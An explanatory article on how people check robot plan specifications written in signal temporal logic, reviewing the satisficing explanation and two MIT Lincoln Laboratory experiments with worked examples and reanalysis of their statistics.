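# Satisficing when people check plans against a specification

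## What it takes to check a specification of plans

A specification is a set of rules that a system's behaviour must obey. The specification of a delivery robot might list the rooms it must visit, the places it must avoid and the time by which it must return. A plan is one complete sequence of actions, which papers on robots also call a trajectory or a trace. The rules rarely settle every movement, so they leave open many plans, and the robot's software picks one. The intent is what the user wants from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down. The robot may carry out any plan the specification permits, so all of them must fulfil the intent, and in practice a person often has to check that they do.

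People often get this check wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found that participants tended to approve specifications that permitted failures. They suggested that participants may have done this because they looked for one plan that worked and stopped there. Psychologists and economists call this satisficing. It matters whether stopping early causes the errors, because someone who stops too soon needs different help from someone who misreads the rules.

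### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking of a system into verification, which establishes that the system obeys its specification, and validation, which establishes that a system obeying the specification would give users what they want. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes this division from an IEEE software engineering standard and mentions that people in other fields define validation a little differently or doubt that the two jobs are distinct.

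A computer can do much of the verifying, by simulating the system many times or by proving mathematically that it never breaks a rule. Validation depends on an intent that may exist only in somebody's head. Hurley and colleagues give "watch out for nearby cyclists" as an example of something a user may want but an engineer will struggle to put into a formula. If someone wrote the whole intent as a formula, software could compare it with the specification, but a person would still have to check that this formula captured the intent. Hurley and colleagues also quote the software-safety engineer Nancy Leveson on why this matters: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors."

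People now need to check more specifications than they used to. In robotics, formal synthesis methods automatically generate a robot's behaviour from a specification. These methods typically guarantee that the behaviour satisfies the specification, according to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026). That guarantee is worth little if the specification is wrong. Language models have spread the problem beyond robots, since they now write much of the code and many of the plans that people used to write. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, predicts that generating code from high-level specifications will become the dominant way of developing software, and warns that researchers understand little about how to check a specification against a user's intent. The seminar's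 participants did not fully agree on who should do the checking. One working group wanted language models to generate and explain specifications but only humans to validate them, while another listed using models as judges among the promising approaches.

According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), engineers also use language models to translate requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic specifications, but the models make enough errors that the task needs accurate human supervision.

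### Rules about time

The experiments on robot specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must be true within given time limits. Its simplest statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as "the robot is less than 20 metres from the wifi router" or "the robot's battery is above 20%". The operator G means that a statement must hold throughout a time interval, and F means that it must hold at some moment in the interval.

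G, for "globally", requires something to hold at every moment of an interval. With time in minutes, the formula G[0,30](battery above 20%) is true of a plan if the battery stays above 20% throughout the first half hour. One dip to 19% at minute 12 makes it false. F, for "finally", requires something to hold at some moment of the interval. F[0,30](robot at the charger) is true of a plan in which the robot reaches the charger once, at minute 3, and then leaves, and also of a plan in which it arrives at minute 30.

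Tumova and colleagues associate G with safety and F with reaching things, and a useful specification normally needs both. Each operator can be written using the other and "not". For example, the battery is always above 20% exactly when there is no moment at which it isn't. STL also has a numerical version, which scores by how wide a margin a plan satisfies a formula. A G formula gets the score of the worst moment in its interval, and an F formula gets the score of the best.

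Formulas from real systems are harder to read. Siu and colleagues reprint one that an algorithm inferred from data. It has the form "(A and B) or (not A and C)", where A is G[470,491](z < 1.69), B is G[473,490](v ≥ 3.31), with v a velocity, and C is F[473,491](y < 10.54). In English, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise y must be below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. Anyone can follow this translation with a little patience, but it does little to show whether a machine that obeys the formula will do what its owner wants.

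### When a specification is valid

G and F are about the moments within one plan. Validity is about all the plans that a specification permits. Call a permitted plan a winning plan if it fulfils the intent and a losing plan if it violates the intent. Siu and colleagues count a specification as valid if and only if every plan that satisfies it wins, and they class a specification that no plan can satisfy as invalid too. In symbols, let P be the set of plans that satisfy the specification and W the set of plans that fulfil the intent. The specification is valid exactly when

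P ≠ ∅ and P ⊆ W,

that is, when some plan satisfies it and every plan that satisfies it fulfils the intent.

P must not be empty, because logicians count any claim about every member of an empty set as true. Without this requirement, a specification that required the robot to be inside the kitchen and outside it at the same moment would pass as safe. Both sets also depend on the setting, so the same rules can be valid on one map and invalid on another with an extra obstacle.

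A checker who satisfices finds one winning plan and approves. That checker has established

P ∩ W ≠ ∅,

or in words, that some permitted plan fulfils the intent. It follows that P is not empty, so one half of the definition is in hand. The other half is as open as before, except that the checker can now rule out the case in which every permitted plan loses.

A losing plan is far more informative than a winning one, because a single losing plan refutes the claim that every permitted plan wins. Hurley and colleagues required some of their participants to support an answer of "invalid" with one losing plan and an answer of "valid" with three winning plans. They describe the losing plan as "effectively a proof by contradiction" and acknowledge that three winning plans are not an exhaustive search. For a robot that moves through continuous space, there are usually infinitely many permitted plans,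 so a checker who wants to be certain has to reason about them in general.

Checking whether one given plan satisfies the rules is a much smaller task than checking the specification itself, and software can do it automatically.

### One bad path in 252

A robot starts in the bottom-left cell of a 6 by 6 grid and has to reach the top-right cell, moving one cell at a time, only right or up. Every path has five moves right and five moves up in some order, so there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 paths. The bottom-right cell contains a hazard. Exactly one path enters that cell, the one that makes all five moves right before the first move up.

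The user wants the robot to reach the goal and stay out of the hazard, but the specification requires only that it reach the goal within ten moves, written F[0,10](robot at the goal) with time counted in moves. All 252 paths satisfy the specification, but one of them enters the hazard and so does not win, which makes the specification invalid.

Suppose a checker draws three different paths at random and examines each. The chance that all three win is

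(251/252) × (250/251) × (249/250) = 249/252,

or about 98.8%. More generally, a checker who examines n different paths misses the losing one with probability (252 − n)/252.

| Different paths examined | Chance that all of them win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 96.0% |
| 50 | 80.2% |
| 126 | 50.0% |
| 251 | 0.4% |

Even after 251 wins, the remaining path may lose, so no number of winning plans short of all of them proves validity. Sampling is close to useless on larger grids. An 11 by 11 grid has 184,756 corner-to-corner paths, and again only one runs through the bottom-right cell.

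Adding one rule, G[0,10](robot not in the bottom-right cell), repairs the specification and leaves 251 paths, all of them winning. If the engineer instead added a rule that the robot must never leave the bottom row, no path would satisfy both rules and P would be empty.

One of the 252 permitted paths fails, so a robot that picked its path at random would fail about 0.4% of the time. Planning software rarely picks at random. Suppose that the planner minimises energy and that cells in higher rows take more energy to cross. The lowest-energy path then stays in the bottom row for as long as possible and climbs the right-hand edge, through the hazard. This planner takes that path every time, so its failure rate is 100%, even though the specification permits the same 252 paths.

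The arithmetic applies to plans drawn at random, which is not how people imagine them. Someone who notices the hazard on the map may start there and ask whether the rules let the robot reach it, a question that is quick to answer on a grid of any size, but someone who pictures a sensible route to the goal may never think of the corner.

### Why stopping early usually makes sense

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, can rank all their outcomes and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a more modest model, which he illustrated with the sale of a house. Offers arrive one after another, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The owner settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes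 the first offer that reaches it. A person's standard tends to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Simon used the word "satisfice" for such behaviour in a 1956 paper, which is the one that Siu and colleagues cite.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of research and concludes that how well satisficing works depends on the situation. When a person knows all the options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities, satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best choice. It can do better than more complex methods when nobody can foresee the outcomes, or when there are too many to compute, as in chess.

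Fire commanders seem to decide in much the same way. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 experienced firefighters, who averaged 23 years in the job, each about one difficult and unusual incident. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have acted in more than one way. In over 80% of these cases, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what was typical for it, without considering a second option. The researchers found any evidence of side-by-side comparison in fewer than 12%. The evidence depends on the commanders' memories, and the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives. But they first pressed the commanders for accounts of deliberate comparison and accepted a different account only when they could not get one, which should have made this result less likely.

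The team called its explanation the recognition-primed decision model. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes how a commander who has doubts about an option plays it out mentally. If it works, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to modify it, and turns to another option only if that fails. The first option that came to an experienced commander was usually workable, and about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute, so there was little to gain from looking for a better one. This is a finding about experts in their own field. When Klein looked at 25 poor decisions, the most common cause by far was lack of experience.

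The house owner and the fire commander both have incomplete information, and each acts only on the option they choose. The options they never considered can do no harm, however bad, because nobody carries them out. A commander who has found one safe way into a building does not need to know that nine other ways would have been fatal.

### When something else chooses the plan

A person who checks a specification approves the rules, and then a planner, a language model or another person picks one of the permitted plans. Permitted plans that the checker never considered therefore matter, because the system may carry out any one of them.

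Computer science distinguishes an angelic and a demonic reading of nondeterministic programs, which are programs whose text leaves some choices open. Such a program is correct on the angelic reading if some way of making those choices succeeds, and on the demonic reading only if every way does. The demonic reading applies whether the choices are made by a coin, an energy-saving planner or a saboteur, because the guarantee has to hold whoever or whatever chooses. Validity is a demonic standard. The specification "reach the goal in ten moves" fails it but passes an angelic check, which requires only one winning plan.

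Simon had already built this difference into his model. In it, an option may have several possible outcomes, and the procedure looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. He illustrates it with chess. White finds a move that leads to a won position if Black plays in a certain way. Before settling on it, White goes through Black's other replies, and if one of them spoils the win, White may reject the move and try another. White is satisficing, since White accepts the first move that survives this check and does not look for a better one. But White can stop early only when searching through White's own moves, because every reply by Black needs an answer. Checking the replies need not be laborious. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, out of roughly 10²⁴ that the rules allowed.

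For someone checking a robot, the specification corresponds to White's move and the permitted plans correspond to Black's replies. A checker who satisficed as White does would accept the first valid specification rather than hold out for a more elegant one. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop at the first winning plan, which is like playing a chess move because one of Black's possible replies would lose. They call this "satisficing", Simon's word, but in Simon's own example it would be an unfinished check.

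The demonic standard may be too strict. People accept small risks, and a specification under which one plan in a million wastes some battery may be good enough. Simon lists both a pessimistic rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome, and a probabilistic rule, which judges it by its expected payoff. To use the probabilistic rule, a checker has to know how likely the system is to pick each permitted plan. The specification does not contain that information, which depends on the planner and may change with the next software update. If the checker knows how the planner chooses, and failure would have minor consequences, then requiring every permitted plan to succeed is probably excessive. If failure could injure someone, or nobody knows how the planner chooses, the strict definition seems right.

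A checker might approve an invalid specification after seeing one winning plan for either of two reasons. The checker may have thought the question was whether the specification can work, and answered that question correctly. Or the checker may have understood that every plan must win, but lost patience after trying one or two plans and finding no problem. Clearer instructions might correct the misunderstanding but would do little about the impatience.

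## The 2023 capture-the-flag experiment

The suggestion that people satisfice when they check specifications comes from an experiment that Siu and colleagues ran at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with funding from the US Department of Defense. According to MIT News (2023), the experiment is part of a larger project to let people who work with robots, especially in the military, teach the robots tasks directly. Anyone who teaches a robot this way needs to know what it has learned. Some learning algorithms present their results as a specification in temporal logic, and researchers often call such specifications "interpretable", meaning roughly that people can understand them.

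### An untested claim

A specification can have an exact meaning that few people manage to work out. It may still seem easier to understand than a neural network, which has a vast number of unlabeled parameters. Most numbers in a specification stand for something, such as a distance or a time, and a short specification fits into a few lines of text. Ho Chit Siu told MIT News that researchers were confusing having an exact meaning with being easy to understand, and that almost nobody was checking whether people understood the specifications.

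To check the evidence for the claim that people can interpret formal specifications, Siu and colleagues searched a database of academic papers for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers, 25 of which made the claim. They gave a paper one point if it cited social science to support its way of making specifications interpretable, and a second if its algorithm also used that research. They gave a separate point for any test in which people other than the paper's authors interpreted the specifications its method produced. Three of the 25 papers earned the citation point, and none earned any other, so none had tested its claim on people.

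The scoring method came from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), who argued in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. Miller's team scored 23 workshop papers and found no tests with people either. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reported a far larger search, run at Lincoln Laboratory. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI it covered, 128, or 0.7%, tested a method on people.

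That percentage is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues looked for tests only in the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Of two smaller surveys they cite, one found tests with users in about a fifth of papers and the other in about a third. The temporal logic survey does not have this weakness, since the researchers scored all 25 papers, but those papers came from a single search.

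### The participants and their task

Sixty-two adults completed the experiment. Most were members of the general public from MIT's volunteer pool for behavioural research. To find experts, Siu and colleagues also emailed research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to describe systems and prove things about them. They left out groups they were affiliated with.

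Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5 and described their experience. Some mistook everyday arithmetic for formal logic, so the researchers lowered ratings that the descriptions did not support, and never raised any. After these adjustments, 13 participants had a rating of 4 or 5, which the researchers counted as familiar, and 49 had a lower rating.

The participants then learned the rules of a simple grid-based game of capture the flag, the notation of signal temporal logic and how to read a decision tree. They answered practice questions on the game and on each specification format, and got feedback after every question. In the main part, each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a pool of 60.

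A blue team has to reach a flag and carry it back to its home region. Some maps also contain red opponents, which blue must avoid and which never move. The intent is that blue wins, and the participants had to choose between three answers:

- the specification is valid;
- it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid because it permits plans in which blue loses.

They also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

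Everyone received $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each correct answer. A $25 bonus for the most correct answers brought the maximum payment to $50.

### One case

The screen showed each participant the map on the left, the specification in the middle, and the questions about validity and confidence on the right. A note gave any other information they needed, for example, that red would not move.

A simple case in this style might use a grid with columns numbered 0 to 6 and rows numbered 0 to 4. Blue starts in column 0, row 2. Its home region is columns 0 and 1, and the flag is in column 6, row 2. A red opponent stands halfway between them, in column 3, row 2, and catches blue if blue steps onto its square. Blue can wait or move one square per step, but not diagonally. With x for blue's column, y for its row, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the specification reads:

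F[0,8](x = 6 ∧ y = 2) ∧ G[0,8]¬(x = 3 ∧ y = 2) ∧ F[9,20](x ≤ 1)

That is the formula format. The text format put the symbols into English, gave each statement its own line and indented the nested parts. For this specification it would come out roughly as follows:

- at some moment from step 0 to step 8, blue is in column 6 and row 2; and
- at every moment from step 0 to step 8, blue is not in column 3 and row 2; and
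- at some moment from step 9 to step 20, blue is in column 0 or 1.

In the decision-tree format, each statement became a branching point, where the reader follows one branch if the statement is true and the other if it is false. Siu and colleagues included this format because existing algorithms that learn specifications produce such trees, and because the machine learning literature often describes decision trees as interpretable by nature.

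The correct answer is that blue can lose, because the rule that keeps blue off red's square stops applying at step 8, just as blue reaches the flag. Blue may then walk straight home along row 2 and step onto red's square at step 11, and this route satisfies all three rules. The specification looks sensible, and a winning plan also satisfies it. In that plan, blue goes around red, reaches the flag at step 8, goes around red again and is home by step 14.

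Small changes to the numbers give the other answers. If the rule about red's square lasts until step 20, the specification is valid. If blue has to reach the flag by step 7, no plan can satisfy the specification, because going around red takes eight moves.

### Accuracy

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of their 30 cases correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 6.1 (20%). They did better than random choice among the three answers, which would score 33%. However, someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

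Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those under which blue could lose. Siu and colleagues compared each participant's right and wrong answers and reported the difference as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations and is conventionally considered large at 0.8. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but wrong answers outnumbered right ones where blue could lose (d = −1.12).

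The negative result is less striking on its own than it looks, because a person guessing among three answers would be wrong twice as often as right on every kind of case. But participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, which a guesser would not be. Together, the two results show that people leaned towards answering "valid". Since participants got more than half of the valid specifications right but only 45% of all cases, they cannot have got much more than 40% of the invalid ones right.

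Scores also varied more than they would have if all 62 participants had answered in the same way. Random guessing would have given a standard deviation of about 2.6 correct answers. Always answering "valid" would have given about 2, because some people would have drawn more valid cases than others. The actual standard deviation was 6.1, so participants must have differed a good deal in skill, effort or method.

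### Format, complexity and training

Siu and colleagues expected people to do better with the text and the decision trees than with raw formulas, but found no significant effect of format on accuracy. Afterwards, participants tended to say they preferred the text, and several stressed how much it helped to have the symbols explained. Some found the trees the hardest format, while others found them the easiest. These preferences were small and did not match any detectable difference in performance.

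Complexity had no significant effect either, whether measured by the number of symbols (17 to 49) or by how deeply the statements were nested. There was a slight trend towards more errors as complexity increased, and the researchers think stronger influences may have hidden a real effect. The range was also narrow, since no rule set was longer than a paragraph, and Siu told MIT News that those in any real system would be much longer. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people would do as well with longer specifications.

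Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and scores varied widely even among the 13 participants who were familiar with them. The familiar and unfamiliar groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave each of the three answers, but with only 13 people in one group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

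Siu and colleagues note in the experts' defense that work in formal methods seldom involves checking specifications by hand. An expert may spend years constructing rules and very little time looking for ways a system could obey them and still fail. The researchers suggest that practice in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful for this kind of checking.

### Confidence

Participants were very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09), though the difference was statistically significant. If the ratings were normally distributed, one participant's average confidence on correct answers would exceed another's on incorrect answers about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

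The familiar group was very confident throughout, and Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between its confidence in right and wrong answers. The difference was still small among unfamiliar participants (d = 0.12).

In this experiment, doubtful answers contained hardly more errors than the others, so sending only the doubtful approvals to a second checker would not be an effective way to save effort. The people a team would most likely have asked for a second opinion were also the ones whose confidence was the least reliable guide to whether their answers were correct.

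### Where the idea of satisficing came from

Siu and colleagues use the term "affirmation bias" for the tendency to judge specifications valid whether or not they are. They saw signs of a similar bias when they reanalysed another team's data on linear temporal logic, a related language. They worry that people with this bias will tend to miss the failures the check is supposed to catch.

The error rate was especially high on specifications under which blue could lose. The researchers write that this "may point to a satisficing heuristic on the participants' part", in which people "are only looking for a single winning plan per specification".

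The "may" is justified because the experiment recorded an answer and a confidence rating for each case, but not which plans a participant imagined, in what order, or what made them stop. Someone who approved the specification in the example above would have given the same answer whether they pictured the safe round trip and moved on or pictured nothing at all.

### Five explanations

At least five things could have led people to approve too many specifications: stopping after finding one winning plan, approving by default, misreading the notation, taking "always wins" to mean "can win", and making little effort. Several could have affected the same person at once, but they do not all lead to the same mistakes.

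A participant who stopped after finding one winning plan would judge valid specifications correctly. They would also do well when no plan was possible, because they would find no winning plan. They would make errors on specifications that permit both winning and losing plans, most often where the losing plans are unusual or hard to imagine. An experimenter could test this by varying how easily the losing plans come to mind while keeping the rules equally hard to read.

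Participants who answer "valid" unless something looks wrong don't need to search for a plan. They would wrongly approve many specifications that no plan can satisfy, as well as those under which blue can lose. Siu and colleagues connect this affirmation bias to older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information than positive, tend to avoid the extra effort, and prefer to leave things as they are. They propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, since a habit of saying "valid" wouldn't help them choose. This format might also help people who stop early, because they would find a winning plan under more than one of the specifications and would have to look further.

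Misreading the rules could bias answers towards or away from "valid". In the example, a reader who overlooks the "8" in G[0,8] will think blue must stay off red's square for the whole game, and can then wrongly answer "valid" despite reasoning perfectly about every plan. A reader who misses the rule about red's square will correctly conclude that blue can lose. Misreading therefore explains a lean towards "valid" only if people mostly take the rules to be stricter than they are, or fill gaps in the rules by assuming that the robot acts sensibly.

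Siu and colleagues found no sign that the English text raised scores, as it should have if unfamiliar symbols had been the main obstacle. Some participants still said that the symbols had held them back. Translation leaves part of the difficulty in place, because a person can understand every word of "at every moment from step 0 to step 8" and still forget to ask what happens at step 9.

Participants could also have gone wrong by misreading the word "always." According to MIT News, they were asked, in effect, "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Someone who took this to mean "can it win?" would give the same answers as someone who stopped at one winning plan, so accuracy scores cannot distinguish the two. Showing both people a losing plan might distinguish them. The person who had stopped early would change their answer, but the person who had misread the question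 would have no reason to, since blue could still win some other way.

This misunderstanding was probably not widespread. One of the three answer choices called a specification invalid because it permits plans in which blue loses, so participants saw something close to the correct standard with every question. They had also practised with feedback. But people can pass a few practice questions and then gradually go back to answering an easier question over the next 30 cases.

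Some participants may not have tried very hard. If they chose at random, they would score 33% on every kind of case, and if they clicked "valid" each time, they would look like people with a strong default to affirm. The pay gave them little reason to do better unless they thought they could win the bonus. Without it, the average participant earned about $14, while a random guesser would have earned about $12 and a person who always clicked "valid" about $15. If low effort is the problem, higher pay should improve scores. Very fast answers would also suggest low effort, but Siu and colleagues do not report how long people took. Low effort is plausible because Hurley and colleagues judged that eight participants in their 2024 follow-up had given up on the task.

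### What the scores rule out

The scores allow a rough test of these explanations. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid. The rest were split unevenly between those that no plan could satisfy and those under which blue could lose. Let s be the share of the whole pool that no plan could satisfy. The expected scores of some idealised checkers are as follows.

| Checker | Valid | No plan possible | Blue can lose | Expected score |
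|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons perfectly | right | right | right | 100% |
| Stops at one winning plan, otherwise perfect | right | right | wrong | 50% + s |
| Takes "always wins" as "can win", otherwise perfect | right | right | wrong | 50% + s |
| Always answers "valid" | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Chooses at random | right 1 time in 3 | right 1 time in 3 | right 1 time in 3 | 33% |

If 6 of the 60 specifications had no possible plan, s would be 10% and a checker who stopped at one winning plan would score at least 60%. The score would be higher if some of the specifications permitted only losing plans, or if the checker sometimes thought of a losing plan before a winning one.

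The participants scored 45% on average. Because s is greater than zero, people whose only fault was stopping early would have scored above 50%, so satisficing cannot be the only source of error. With 62 participants, the margin of error on the average is about five percentage points either way. A true average of 50% is therefore only just compatible with the data, and the higher average expected from pure satisficers is even less so. The wide spread of individual scores is also evidence against everyone using the same strategy.

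Something besides early stopping must have lowered scores, though early stopping may still have caused much of the drop. Suppose that s is 10% and that every answer is either a guess or comes from a checker who stops at one winning plan. About 56% of the answers would have to be guesses to bring the average down to 45%, so early stopping would account for less than half of them. The true mixture was surely messier, since people also make mistakes when they aren't guessing.

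Other mixtures fit about as well. If half of all answers were guesses and the other half came from people who stop after finding one winning plan, 67% of answers would be right on valid specifications and 17% on those under which blue can lose. Both percentages would be the same if people who always answer "valid" took the place of those who stop early. The two mixtures would differ only on specifications that no plan can satisfy, where 67% of answers would be right in the mixture with early stoppers and 17% in the one with people who always answer "valid".

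In this design, the specifications without a possible plan best distinguish a search that stops early from no search at all. Siu and colleagues report tests for the valid specifications and for those under which blue could lose, but not for these. Even a high score on them would not show whether people had stopped early or had misunderstood "always".

### How far the results carry

Siu and colleagues do not claim that people who check real robots would perform as their participants did. They note that all the participants, including the experts, were new to the task. People who check specifications for a living might learn where to look for failures. Hardly anyone has such a job yet, but the researchers expect that at least some robot users would need this skill if users are to check robots in the way described in the literature.

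The participants also did not know how often specifications in the game were valid. People who work with a real system usually have some sense of this, and it can reasonably influence their judgments. If 99 specifications in 100 were valid, a checker would have good grounds for expecting the next one to be valid. A checker who approved everything would then be correct 99% of the time but would let through every dangerous specification, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure of the checker's usefulness. Siu and colleagues leave open how such expectations would combine with the affirmation bias.

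Finally, participants had little at stake. One who approved a specification under which blue could lose gave up $0.67, the same amount as one who rejected a valid specification. Outside the laboratory, wrongly approving a specification may injure somebody or end the checker's career, which is much worse than the afternoon an engineer may lose when a valid one is rejected. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and the researchers suggest testing whether participants would check more carefully if errors cost them money they already had.

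## The 2024 experiment that made people draw example plans

The 2023 experiment left no record of the plans participants had in mind. In a follow-up, Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, had many participants draw plans before answering. The researchers hoped drawing would help people check specifications. Accuracy barely changed, but the drawings give some evidence of how people went wrong.

### The task

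Fifty-five adults completed the experiment. Most came from the same MIT volunteer pool as before, and only seven had a familiarity rating above 3 out of 5 for formal methods. The game was simpler than capture the flag. Blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player, and red never moved.

Each participant judged ten specifications, each paired with a map. The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols, up from 17 to 49 in 2023, but they used words such as ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY and NOT in place of logical symbols and wrote time limits as "from time A to time B". They described places by coordinates. The researchers avoided rules about distance, such as "always more than 2 spaces from red", because these would have made the task trivial.

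Participants could answer that blue always wins (valid) or that blue can lose (invalid). Every specification permitted at least one plan, so participants no longer needed the third answer from 2023. They received $15 for finishing and $2 for each correct answer.

In the control group, 17 people read the rules and answered. Another 18 also had to draw plans on the map, without feedback. A third group of 16 drew plans with feedback from software, which checked each plan against the specification and rejected any that broke it. Anyone who failed three times in a row could give up and guess, but the researchers scored the guess as wrong. The remaining four people drew plans without feedback while thinking aloud, and the researchers left their scores out of the analysis. Everyone had scratch paper, so some of the control group may have sketched plans too.

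### Why three winning plans prove little

People in the drawing groups had to draw three winning plans before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". The researchers took the idea from active learning, a teaching method in which students do things and think about what they are doing. They cite a 2014 analysis of 225 studies, which found that active learning raised performance and reduced failure rates in science, engineering and mathematics courses.

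A satisficer would have approved after drawing one winning plan, so drawing two more slows approval but adds only evidence of the same kind. The three plans may also be nearly identical, because someone who has found a safe route to the goal can often swap two of its moves to get a second route, then swap another two to get a third. Even three paths chosen at random would rarely include the one bad path in 252, and people trying to draw winning plans are even less likely to include it.

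A losing plan is decisive evidence, but participants had to produce one only if they wanted to answer "invalid", so someone inclined to approve never had to look for one. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing may have focused people's attention on too small a part of what the rules allowed.

The requirements also made answering "valid" more work than answering "invalid", since it took three drawings instead of one. A tired participant in the no-feedback group could answer "invalid" and get away with a single careless drawing. The 2023 experiment gave people no reason to prefer "invalid".

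### Accuracy and time

The researchers excluded eight people whom they judged to have given up. The accuracy and time figures below are for the remaining participants, and the ± values are standard deviations.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 ± 9 |
| Drawing, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 ± 11 |
| Drawing with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 ± 11 |

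All three groups did better than chance (50%), but they did not differ significantly from one another. The paper reports F(2,42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, but the F value is a misprint, since that p-value fits an F of 0.804. Neither value of F is close to significant.

The experiment could have missed a useful improvement because its groups were so small. The two drawing groups together scored between 4 and 5 percentage points higher than the control group, with a margin of error of more than 9 points. Drawing could therefore have raised accuracy by as much as 14 points or lowered it by 5. Scoring guesses as wrong may also have lowered the feedback group's score by a few points, since its members gave up on eight of their 160 questions.

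Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, though the exclusion rules exaggerate the difference a little. The researchers excluded control participants who averaged less than one minute per question, but the minimum for the drawing groups was two minutes. Over ten questions, the drawing groups' minimum comes to 20 minutes, about as long as the average control participant took. The drawing groups took 36 to 40 minutes, still well above either minimum, and most of the extra time probably went into the drawing itself.

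Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15%. If every participant had had the same 65% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15%. So, unlike in 2023, the spread of scores is not evidence that some people were much better at the task than others. But ten questions per person are too few to rule out such differences, and the researchers had already removed the people who seemed to be making the least effort.

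Participants' average confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. Those with more experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics tended to be more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

### Why 65% is not clearly better than 45%

People averaged 45% when checking specifications in 2023 and 65% in 2024. This gap probably overstates how much better they did in 2024, because random guessing would have scored 33% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 18% of the answers in 2023 and 30% in 2024. On this rough model, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

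The third answer in 2023 also meant that a participant who correctly sensed that a specification was faulty could lose the point by choosing the wrong fault, for example by answering that no plan was possible when blue could lose. The same participant would have earned the point in 2024.

The experiments differed in other ways too. The 2024 specifications were longer, which should have made them harder, but the game was simpler and participants had fewer cases to judge. The 2024 average also leaves out the people who gave up. There is no good way to separate these influences, so the two averages cannot show whether the later participants were better at checking. In any case, Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

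### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The instructions were to draw plans that obeyed the specification, but 34% of the plans drawn without feedback broke it. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored whole parts of the specification, and some were too short to mean anything. In the feedback group, the software rejected 108 of 506 plans, or 21%.

Hurley and colleagues compared the no-feedback group's plans with the answers they accompanied. The table shows their findings and what the definition of validity implies.

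| | Participant answers "valid" and draws winning plans | Participant answers "invalid" and draws a losing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is valid | Right answer; plans more often permitted | Wrong answer; the losing plan must break the rules |
| Specification is invalid | Wrong answer; plans more often permitted | Right answer; plan less often permitted |

When a specification was valid, people drew permitted plans more often when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. This was almost inevitable, because a valid specification permits no losing plan, and anyone who drew a losing plan to reject the specification had to draw one that it forbids. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people think.

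On invalid specifications, wrong answers came with permitted plans more often than right answers did (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), which is more surprising. The p-value is probably too small if the test treated one person's ten answers as independent, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some people must have correctly answered "invalid" based on a plan that the rules forbade.

Suppose a specification requires blue to avoid red from time 0 to time 40 and to reach the goal at some point in that period. It is invalid because it allows blue to arrive at time 35, after the game's 30-step limit. A participant overlooks the rule about red, draws a plan in which blue bumps into red at step 5, and answers "invalid". The correct answer earns $2, but the plan is not a counterexample because the specification already forbids it. An engineer who made the same mistake while repairing the specification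 might add a second rule about red and leave the late arrival in place.

Accuracy scores therefore overstate how well people understood the specifications. A score of 65% includes lucky guesses and answers like this one, in which someone was right that the specification was faulty but identified a fault it did not have.

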